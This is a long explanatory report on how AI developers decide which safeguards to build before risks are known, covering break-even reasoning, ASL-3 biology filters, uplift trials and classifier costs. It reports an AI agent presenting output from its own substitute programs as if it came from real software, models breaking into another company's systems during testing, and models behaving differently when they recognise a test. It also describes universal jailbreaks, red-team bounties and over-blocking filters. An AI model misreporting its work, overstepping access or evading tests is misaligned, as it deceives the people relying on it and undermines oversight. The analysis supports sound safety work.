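# How AI companies choose which safeguards to build before they know which they will need

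## The decision and why it is hard

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, and use safeguards to limit the harm they might cause. A safeguard, or mitigation, is any measure that makes harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. Examples include a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make nerve gas, an alarm on the servers that hold the model, and a rule about who gets an account. Many safeguards take months or years to build, so companies have to choose them while still guessing about the dangers. Overestimating the dangers slows a company's products, annoys its customers and ties up scarce staff, while a company that underestimates them may not find out until somebody gets hurt.

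### Who decides

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, top leadership can approve or reject that advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, a report card on the major companies, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to end leadership's power to overrule the group.

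Anthropic's chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's safety policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). The decision then goes to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the policy's 2026 version, notes that both the board and the Trust must approve the decision when Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, meaning the danger its model adds to what other companies' models already pose.

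Google DeepMind is less clear about who makes the final decision. Its policy lists three councils joined by "and/or", as *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025) shows, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found it unclear which body has final authority. At OpenAI and Anthropic, at least, the executives who weigh the danger are also responsible for revenue.

### What the safeguards are and what they cost

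The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, is the broadest survey of safeguards. Some of the technical safeguards it describes change how the model is trained, such as removing hazardous biology papers from the training data. Others run while people use the model, such as filters on questions and answers. Watermarks and similar tools help outsiders recognise AI-generated content. Companies also vet users, release models to small groups first, and guard the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its protections.

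The mix of safeguards changes as a model moves from research to public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes sealed-off test environments ("sandboxes") during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use the model, and protections against misuse at release.

Computing is the easiest cost to see. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work. The system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI will absorb that increase rather than bill customers for it, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI has not given a dollar figure, but a company that spent $100 million a year on computing for such work would pay about $20 million more.

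Delays can be more disruptive. OpenAI also stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it hardened its research systems, and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company did this because its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test, and because an unreleased model called Astra was showing signs of dangerous hacking ability. Anthropic said that same week that it saw no need to slow down. Companies facing such decisions worry, according to Bengio and colleagues, that if they hold back a model for more testing, they may lose customers to a less careful competitor.

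Safeguards also take staff time. Holden Karnofsky, in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, quoted Anthropic as saying that its security and safety teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready for more dangerous models. An engineer who spends six months on a filter for one threat can't spend those months on another, and that loss doesn't appear in any budget. But Anthropic (2026) judged that it had put its first set of stronger safeguards in place "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company".

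### Two meanings of "wasted"

People may call a safeguard wasted because the threat never came and the company could have done without it, or because the company had no good reason to build it, given what it knew at the time. People easily confuse these two complaints. A kitchen fire extinguisher thrown away unused after ten years turned out to be unnecessary, but its owner was not wrong to buy it.

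Conversely, a company that skips a safeguard on a hunch may have been reckless even if no harm results and it saves money.

It can also be hard to tell afterward whether a safeguard was needed. If nobody steals a model from a well-guarded server, the security may have deterred thieves, or no thief may have been interested, and the company may have no way to tell which. Judging whether the safeguard made sense at the time requires knowing what the company then believed about the threat. Companies publish some of this, but Bengio and colleagues note that developers keep much of what they know about safety problems and internal test results private.

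### The basic rule

A simple comparison captures what "justified at the time" means. Let p be the chance that the company will turn out to need the safeguard, L the loss if it needs the safeguard and doesn't have it, and C the cost of the safeguard. The company should build if

p × L > C

or, dividing both sides by L, if p is greater than C / L. That ratio is the break-even probability.

Suppose, for illustration, that a safeguard costs $20 million and the loss without it would be $400 million. The break-even p is then 20 / 400, or 5%. If one expert puts p at 1%, the expected loss is $4 million and the safeguard isn't worth its cost. If another puts p at 20%, the expected loss is $80 million and the safeguard is well worth it. The experts agree about the damage, the cost and the rule, but give opposite advice because they disagree about p.

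Two competent experts can differ twentyfold on p because p is usually a product of several guesses. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that harm requires three things: the model becomes able to help, somebody with bad intentions tries to use it, and nothing else gets in the way. The expert with the lower estimate puts these at 20%, 10% and 50%, which multiply to 1%. The other says 50%, 50% and 80%, which multiply to 20%. Reasonable people could hold either view of each step. Even the last step, which has little to do with AI, can change the answer substantially. Karnofsky pointed out in the Carnegie Endowment primer that tight controls on materials and on DNA synthesis might make a biological weapon infeasible even for someone with an expert adviser.

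Testing the model helps with the first guess less than one would hope. As Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, a test can show that a model is able to do something but not that it is unable, because a better method might bring the ability out. Their best example is from hacking. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better tools and a better working procedure, and it exploited 71% on a single try and all of them when allowed several. That model is long out of date and the benchmark was narrow, but the problem is general. Anyone who had set p from the first result would have set it far too low, and nothing in the data would have shown the error.

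A large enough L can settle the experts' disagreement. If the loss were $4 billion, the break-even would fall to 0.5%, and both would favor building the safeguard. This is why the case for precaution is strongest for catastrophes. But L for a catastrophe is also a guess, and a company that puts no limit on L can justify any safeguard, including ones that crowd out better ones.

### What the rule leaves out

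So far we have assumed that the safeguard works perfectly, arrives on time, addresses one threat and protects whoever pays for it. Relaxing those assumptions changes the break-even point a lot. All the figures below are invented.

| Change to the example | Break-even p | Advice at p = 1% | Advice at p = 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change (C = $20 million, L = $400 million) | 5% | Don't build | Build |
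| The safeguard prevents only half the loss | 10% | Don't build | Build |
| The safeguard also delays a launch, which adds $80 million to C | 25% | Don't build | Don't build |
| The company counts only the tenth of the loss that it would bear itself | 50% | Don't build | Don't build |
| The safeguard answers six threats, each as likely and as costly as the first | 0.8% | Build | Build |

Safeguards usually give only partial protection. Bengio and colleagues found that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to but still fairly often, and that no combination of safeguards is perfectly reliable. Companies therefore stack several layers, hoping that one will catch what another misses. The value of each layer depends on how good the others are, which makes it even harder to quantify.

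The rule also leaves out lead time, which is the time between deciding to build a safeguard and having it work. If a safeguard takes twelve months and the warning comes three months before the safeguard is needed, the company can only stop and wait for nine months or go on unprotected. Some safeguards have to be in place before the model exists. For example, a company has to remove dangerous material from the training data before training starts, and Karnofsky noted that repeating a training run to remove a bit more would be very expensive.

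Companies hope to gain time by watching for precursors, weaker abilities that appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that this is safe to rely on, because the dangerous ability may follow the precursor before the next test, or a single improvement may produce both at once. OpenAI's experience gives some idea of the pace. Strong results from Astra came in on 7 August 2026, and by 18 August the company was announcing a pause and a halted training run. The Hugging Face break-in contributed to that decision, so the late safeguard caused only part of the delay.

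The decision also depends on whose losses the company counts in L. Many harms from AI fall on people who neither built the system nor bought it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of sexual images made without a person's consent, where the victim suffers the psychological and social harm. They add that liability law is unsettled, partly because it is hard to trace a harm back to one design choice. If the company would bear only a tenth of the loss, a purely self-interested company shouldn't build the safeguard even when it believes the more worried expert. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states a wider aim, that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs" for the world at large. A company that sincerely holds this aim has to count the full $400 million and then explain to its investors why it spent money to prevent losses it would never have paid.

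Competitors raise C, since customers can leave, and they can also reduce what the safeguard achieves. If a rival offers an equally capable model without the filter, some of the people the filter turns away will use that model instead. This argument from marginal risk is sound within limits, but every company can apply it to every other, and then nobody builds the filter. Karnofsky hoped for the opposite, a "race to the top" in which companies compete on strong safeguards.

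The break-even is lower for a safeguard that protects against several threats than for one that addresses a single threat, such as a filter for questions about one class of pathogen. Strong security for model weights protects against thieves who want to build weapons or hack, and against rivals who want to run the model with few precautions. Karnofsky thought it would probably also help against risks "not yet on anyone's radar". For such a safeguard, the company should add up p × L over all the threats before comparing the total with C.

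When staff are scarce, a safeguard that passes the test can still be the wrong one to work on this year. If p × L is greater than C for each of ten safeguards, but the company has engineers for only four, it needs to know which four prevent the most loss for the effort.

### Acting early, waiting, and promising

AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Acting early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". They wrote about it for governments, and a company's version differs a little because the company knows more about its own models than any government does and has more to lose from acting. Models also now recognise more often when they are being tested and may behave differently, which makes evidence harder to gather. A dangerous ability could therefore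 go unnoticed until after release.

The first proposed solution was to decide in advance what to do but leave open when to do it. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described it in the Carnegie Endowment primer as "if-then commitments". A company promises that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y will be in place, and that the company will delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. Capability X is called the capability threshold, or what Karnofsky calls the tripwire.

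Karnofsky gives an example involving chemical and biological weapons. The tripwire is a model's ability to coach a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophic weapon with a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. The person has a college education but no special expertise, and has perhaps $50,000 and six months. Once a model has this ability, its developer may release it only if a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may keep it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to get the weights.

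It is hard to tell whether a model has reached the tripwire. The ideal experiment would be to give ordinary people the model and some equipment and see whether they produce a weapon, but nobody can run it. Companies mostly use much easier tests, such as exam questions in biology. A model that does badly on these probably can't coach anyone through making a weapon, but a good score leaves it unclear whether a model can. Karnofsky therefore recommended a buffer, meaning that companies should act when the tests suggest a model is near the tripwire, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it.

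The scheme appeals because the 1% expert and the 20% expert can both agree to it. The 20% expert expects the safeguards to come into force soon, while the 1% expert expects the company to pay for some testing and little else. In terms of the rule, the company delays spending C until it has seen evidence that raises p.

The idea spread fast. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of twelve companies, most of which set capability thresholds that trigger stronger protections. The policies rarely give a value for p. Bengio and colleagues observe that they typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk, unlike the rules in aviation or nuclear power. A capability threshold covers only one of the guesses that go into p, whether the model can do the harmful task. It leaves out whether anyone will try and what else would stop them.

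A threshold can still change what a company has to do. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards during development, as well as at release, for models that reach the level it calls Critical. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. The company said that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

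Karnofsky acknowledged several weaknesses in the approach. No test will ever fully rule out that a model has a tripwire capability. The approach suits a few large disasters better than harms that build up over many small incidents. Careful companies may keep their promises while careless ones move ahead, so Karnofsky suggested an escape clause for a company about to be overtaken by a rival that had made no such promise. Companies also still have to guess, because safeguards take time to build. A company that wants them ready when the model crosses the threshold has to forecast the crossing and start hiring before it. In practice, Anthropic, which rewrote its policy in February 2026, also found that models could stay near a threshold for a long time without anyone being able to say whether they had crossed it.

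### When the company is answering to someone else

The discussion so far assumes that the company is trying to reduce harm without sacrificing too much. Buck Shlegeris, who runs an AI safety research group, has examined when that assumption holds. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* starts with a developer that will give up only a limited amount of an AI system's usefulness to make it safer. Someone who wants more safety can invent techniques that add more safety for the same loss of usefulness, or can persuade the developer to give up more usefulness. Shlegeris calls the second approach raising the safety budget.

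A developer might behave like this for two quite different reasons. A "rushed reasonable developer" shares the safety advocate's beliefs and values but is under pressure, for example because a competitor is a year behind and letting it catch up would be disastrous. Going slowly is then dangerous too, and usefulness can itself mean the chance that nobody else causes a catastrophe. Under "limited political will", the developer cares much less about the risk, but people with some leverage, such as valued employees who might quit, can win concessions up to a limit on the total burden to the company. These people choose the concessions and, because they work there, can check on them, so they pick the ones that reduce risk the most for a given burden. In both cases, the company gets roughly as much risk reduction as it can for what it is willing to give up.

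Shlegeris warns that the model fails when the pressure comes from people with other beliefs or priorities: regulators, the public, or staff who haven't thought much about the question. The company then builds what will satisfy them, so how much a safeguard reduces risk matters less than whether outsiders can understand and verify it, and which groups happen to like it. Suppose two safeguards cost $10 million each. One prevents $50 million of expected harm, but only the company's own engineers can tell whether it works. The other prevents $15 million, and an inspector can confirm in an afternoon that it is in place. A company that answers to the inspector will build the second. Shlegeris considers such cases plausibly more important than the ones the model fits. The argument is theoretical and includes no count of how often each situation arises, but it is a reason not to assume that a company's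 list of safeguards shows what it thinks is most dangerous.

Outside pressure can also improve these decisions. In the table above, the company that counted only its own tenth of the loss built nothing, even when advised by the more worried expert. Regulators, lawsuits and angry customers are the main reasons its decision-makers would take the other nine tenths into account. Under that pressure, the company may build a worse safeguard than its engineers would have chosen, when it would otherwise have built none.

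## Protections against biological weapons, switched on before the need was known

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time, and switched on protections meant to stop people from using it to make weapons. Anthropic said in its announcement that it did not know whether the model needed these protections, and that it might remove them if further testing showed the model was not dangerous enough to need them. Two months later OpenAI took the same precaution with ChatGPT Agent.

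Anthropic's protections were the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which combines filters and monitoring against misuse with security controls on the model weights. The company's policy required ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also required ASL-3 for any model that the company could not show to be well below that level of capability.

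### Acting before the evidence was in

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet that it would apply ASL-3 protections to its next top model, whether or not it had established a need for them by then. Anthropic had judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet safe enough to release without ASL-3. But that model had improved somewhat on test tasks related to biological weapons, and the company expected later models to come near the threshold soon. It wanted the safeguards ready before they were required, and it expected to spend a long time finding and fixing their faults.

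The test results for Opus 4 were then clearly higher. Some outside testers told Anthropic that the model performed differently in kind from any they had tried before. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model from the same generation, also improved but did not come near the threshold, and Anthropic released it without the new filters.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes one test in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) adds that the groups had 8 to 10 people each, all hired contractors, and that the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do at a dangerous task with an AI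 model than with other available tools. The uplift was 2.53-fold for Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for Sonnet 4, according to the comparison of trials in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

A 2.53-fold gain is large, but with groups this small, one or two unusually able people could move the average a lot. The graders were also marking written documents, the kind of work language models do best. Anthropic's only evidence from a laboratory was a 2024 pilot with eight people, which showed no uplift. All eight, including those who had only the internet, did surprisingly well at some basic procedures.

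OpenAI's evidence was no firmer. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web, run programs and carry out long tasks for a user, was the first product OpenAI had classed as "High" for biological risk. A model is classed as High if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the new model could do this, but its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High and the new one was a little better. OpenAI reasoned that improvements that may each look minor can together carry a model over the threshold. A company that waits for an unmistakable jump in a single release could therefore cross the threshold without noticing.

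The test results were mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, gave the agent ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. It answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged one and a half. On a set of virology questions, it did no better than o3. When it couldn't run a piece of biological design software, it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as if it came from the original software. Seven outside experts who spent three to five hours each with the agent thought it could greatly help graduate students with laboratory experience. They also found that it made mistakes that could waste months of a half-trained person's work and thousands of dollars.

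Three weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5 and treated its reasoning model the same way. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeats the sentence about lacking definitive evidence almost word for word.

### What the protections covered

Both companies built their filters for an attacker who would need prolonged help from an AI model. Biosecurity specialists told Anthropic that making a biological weapon takes a lot of knowledge and skill, often fails, and usually involves at least one step where people get stuck. A model would therefore be most useful to an attacker by answering many questions over a long period. OpenAI's experts likewise thought that an attacker would need weeks or months of persistent questioning.

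If that picture is right, a single leaked answer matters little. The serious danger is a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer a whole range of forbidden questions, because an attacker who has one can keep asking. Anthropic aimed its ASL-3 protections at universal jailbreaks.

Its main tool was a set of classifiers, AI systems that read requests and answers in real time and block the dangerous ones. To build them, Anthropic wrote down which uses were prohibited, borderline or plainly fine, had a model generate example conversations of each kind, and trained the classifiers on the examples. Slower checks later look for anything the classifiers missed. The company also pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks, and works with firms that watch public forums and black markets for new ones. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need can get exemptions. Anthropic expected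 the classifiers to add moderately to its computing costs and to block some harmless questions.

Anthropic also deliberately left some things out of ASL-3. The safeguards were not meant to stop jailbreaks that work only on isolated questions, hide widely available facts such as the formula of the nerve agent sarin, or address harms unrelated to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, so for the other three Anthropic still relied mostly on training the model to refuse. The company did not publish its detailed accounts of how an attack might go, for fear of encouraging one. That is sensible, but it means outsiders can't check whether such a narrow filter targets the right things.

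OpenAI used a slightly wider threat model, which included experts who want help with known biological agents as well as novices. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, then a slower reasoning model checks whether each answer is too dangerous to show. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse to help with weapons and to withhold detailed instructions for research that could be used for good or harm. It also bans users who seek such help, and may report extreme cases to the police.

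In testing before release, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions, and OpenAI fixed all seven. A safeguard built only once the need was certain would still have had those flaws when skilled attackers first tried to break it. Anthropic's wish to start fixing faults early makes more sense given these results.

### A trial in a real laboratory

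To learn whether AI helps people who have to work with their hands, Anthropic co-sponsored a much larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The nonprofit Active Site ran it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported the results on 18 February 2026. ("LLM" stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

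The 153 participants were novices recruited around Boston, most of them undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 could use AI models and the internet, and 76 could use the internet alone. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. They worked alone on five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Together, the tasks model the work of building a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants received safety training and were told the goal of each task, but were given no instructions for reaching it. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

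The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. These models included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had decided to protect.

The main measure, which Hong and colleagues fixed in advance, was how many people would complete the core sequence of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed it, compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favorable to AI about three times in four.

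Nine finishers are too few to show much about whether AI helped. If three more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead, 9.1% to 6.6%. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the expected result would have been nine or ten finishers in the AI group against the internet group's five, and chance could easily create or hide a gap that size. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial like theirs had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They had planned for many more finishers, but the work turned out to be harder than their advisers and pilot tests had suggested. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter to AI raising it 2.6-fold.

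The results for individual tasks were more informative. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The P value was 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, 79.7% to 62.5%, and statistically significant. This second comparison is weaker than it looks, because excluding people who quit can undo the balance that random assignment created between the groups. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

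Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task of this kind 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 85% chance of any benefit. They also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the control group completed 21 of those steps. They designed the combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than the measure they fixed beforehand. I would still rely mainly on it to interpret the trial, and conclude that some help is more likely than none and that a huge effect on the average task is unlikely.

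### Four times as accurate on a screen

A second study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict all this. The study gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems that need only a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On four of the sets, their scores could be compared with those of experts working without AI, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three.

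The study has weaknesses. Only ten people without a scientific background worked through six of the eight problem sets, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did the other two. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so beating them is less impressive than it sounds. But even the low end of the interval is a large effect, at the very top of the range that Hong and colleagues found plausible for laboratory tasks.

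Both results can be right because they measure different things. A fourfold gain in answering questions would carry over to the laboratory only if not knowing the answers were what held people back, and over eight weeks people with an internet connection can look up a great deal. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, similarly suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

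Novices also struggled to get good help from the models. In molecular cloning, the models often gave wrong answers that beginners lacked the knowledge to notice. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. People who used AI more did no better at cell culture than those who used it less. Zhang and colleagues found that even in tasks done on a computer, the models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. A novice who learned to use the models well might therefore gain more than either study measured. So might someone with a little university biology, whom neither study was designed to test.

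The laboratory result is more reassuring if tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to put into words, is a strong barrier. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that relying on this barrier creates a false sense of security. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself the complex chemistry needed for a bomb. Their example comes from chemistry rather than virology, but the trial gives them some support, because more than half of the internet-only novices managed cell culture, which supposedly depends on tacit knowledge. The same novices mostly failed at the full sequence, so tacit knowledge seems to be a real barrier at some steps but a low one at others.

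### What experts had expected

Companies that can't measure a risk can ask people who study it. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 forecasters with strong records of predicting world events. They asked how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, and how AI would change the odds.

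The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most participants did not expect AI to do that until after 2030. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, reports that o3 had already done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

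Taken literally, the experts' answers meant that the risk had already risen fivefold a month before Anthropic released Opus 4. But when the institute surveyed another panel later in 2025, before its members knew the laboratory trial's result, the median risk was again 0.3%. The panels and the exact questions differed, so the comparison is rough. Perhaps the later panel hadn't heard about o3, or had decided that passing the test meant less than the first panel had thought.

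That later survey also asked people to predict the trial's outcome. Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the median forecasts with the actual result in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Superforecasters are people with a track record of accurate predictions.

| Share completing the core sequence | Internet only | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast by virologists | 30% | 40% |
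| Forecast by superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Forecast by all 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

So experts underestimated how soon AI would pass the tests and overestimated how much an AI that passed them would help a beginner in the lab. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off. A company relying on expert opinion in early 2025 would have thought the capability was years away. A few months later, it might have expected novices with AI to do far better than they did.

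Learning the result changed opinions only a little. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Experts were more hopeful about safeguards. When Williams and colleagues asked them to imagine that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. With safeguards in place it fell to 0.4%, which removes about nine tenths of the increase. But the lower estimate assumed that companies would protect their models against jailbreaks and keep the weights private, and that governments would require firms that make synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Because the question combined these safeguards, the answers don't show how much of the reduction a filter at one company would deliver.

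### Neither low nor high

Six days after the date on the laboratory study, Anthropic reported that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Those tests also weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity". It had hoped extensive laboratory work would settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

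OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 while the trial was still running, and the results came out six months after it ended. If Anthropic had waited for them, it would have had to hold Opus 4 back for nine months or sell it without ASL-3 protections, and it still would not have known afterwards whether the model needed them. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst that the leading models could do.

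Anthropic treated doubt about whether the protections were needed as reason enough to switch them on. It had hoped that reaching the threshold would also help it persuade competitors and governments to take precautions, but it found that its uncertainty weakened that case.

Faster trials exist, but they lose much of the laboratory study's value. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection compared novices using its new model, Beam, with novices using a rival model, Kimi K3. Participants wrote plans for reconstructing a virus but did no laboratory work. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges a small sample, an outlier and findings that were not statistically significant, but still concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial was too small to support that conclusion, just as nine finishers were too few to show that AI was useless in the laboratory.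 Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

Anthropic has meanwhile moved on to a harder question, whether its models could replace the rare specialists needed to design a new kind of weapon. The evidence on this question may be even weaker. MCNAIR reviewed the company's decision on Claude Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, and found that the tests with human experts may have involved fewer than ten people, and only three for chemical weapons.

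### Whether the protections were needed

An accident at Anthropic came close to testing what happens without the filters. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with the company's models and rate their answers, because a setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record-keeping. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which cites the company's August 2026 risk report.

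When Anthropic found out, it had one of its models search all the messages people had sent. The search flagged 1,197 conversations, nearly all of which came from the company's own teams or from people paid to attack the model. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The filters would probably have prevented nothing serious among these contractors. But they were hired workers doing assigned tasks, and most had no reason to suspect that the filters were off. Would-be attackers are rare, so their absence among 50,000 contractors is weak evidence about the general public. The gap in coverage is more worrying. For eleven months, Anthropic had less of its early protection in place than it thought, on platforms where, by its own account, an attacker could probably have got a job. It has since raised its estimate of the risk in February 2026 from "very low" to "low".

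In September 2026 WDBO reported that an Anthropic study of misuse had described unnamed actors attempting research that could have led to biological weapons. Attempting such research is still far from having a weapon, and the laboratory trial suggests that most beginners would get stuck.

None of this establishes that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and the trial makes it somewhat less likely that it did, at least for complete novices. *CB Threat Models*, a second-hand summary of Anthropic's safety documents, reports that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, released to some users in 2026, had probably crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training. If this is right, the protections became necessary within about a year of being switched on, and Anthropic already had filters that had been through a year of attacks and repairs.

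The decision was also a good bet given what the company knew in May 2025. In the experts' influenza scenario, the package of safeguards cut the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points, which would save an average of 850 lives a year for an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. If one company's filters contributed only a hundredth of that benefit, they would still save eight or nine lives a year on average. The scenario assumes novices far more capable than those Hong and colleagues observed, so the true figure for Opus 4 was surely lower. But Anthropic was also gaining practice for later models, at a cost it later called reasonable.

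The protections have proved harder to switch off than to switch on. Anthropic had reserved the right to remove them if Opus 4 proved to be below its threshold, and OpenAI had no firm evidence that its models were above its own threshold. But by the time anyone had laboratory results for the mid-2025 models, both companies were selling newer models, and the results did not apply to them. In August 2026 OpenAI was still treating its latest models as High for biological risk.

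## What filters cost when they block too much

Because the biology protections stayed on, every message to these models passes through a filter. Hardly any users want a weapon, but they still bear part of the burden, because filters use computing time and sometimes block harmless requests, errors that engineers call false positives. Between January 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic made its filters far cheaper to run, then greatly broadened them, and then narrowed some of them.

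### How a filter decides

Anthropic's filters grew out of a method that Sharma, Tong and colleagues published in January 2025 in *Constitutional Classifiers*. A model generates training examples from a set of written rules, the "constitution". For chemical weapons, the rules allow explaining high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. The researchers translate and paraphrase the examples and disguise some with known jailbreak techniques, so the classifier learns to recognise a subject in different wording. They also add harmless material collected from contractors, which teaches the classifier what not to block.

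The filter's first classifier reads each request before the main model answers. If the request passes, the model starts to write, and after each token (a word or part of a word) a second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a fixed threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

The classifiers are language models too, so the company pays for extra computing on every message, harmless or not. They also misjudge some messages. Lowering the threshold for blocking stops more attacks, but it also blocks more harmless requests, such as questions about chemistry homework. Only a classifier that is better at telling the two apart can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

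Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of their classifiers. To test the first, they invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. After more than 3,000 hours, nobody had obtained all ten answers at even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But this version refused far more requests than later ones. The second version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. Those increases are moderate, but this version had faced only automated tests, so the results don't show whether it would resist human attackers as well as the stricter one did.

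### A cheap check before an expensive one

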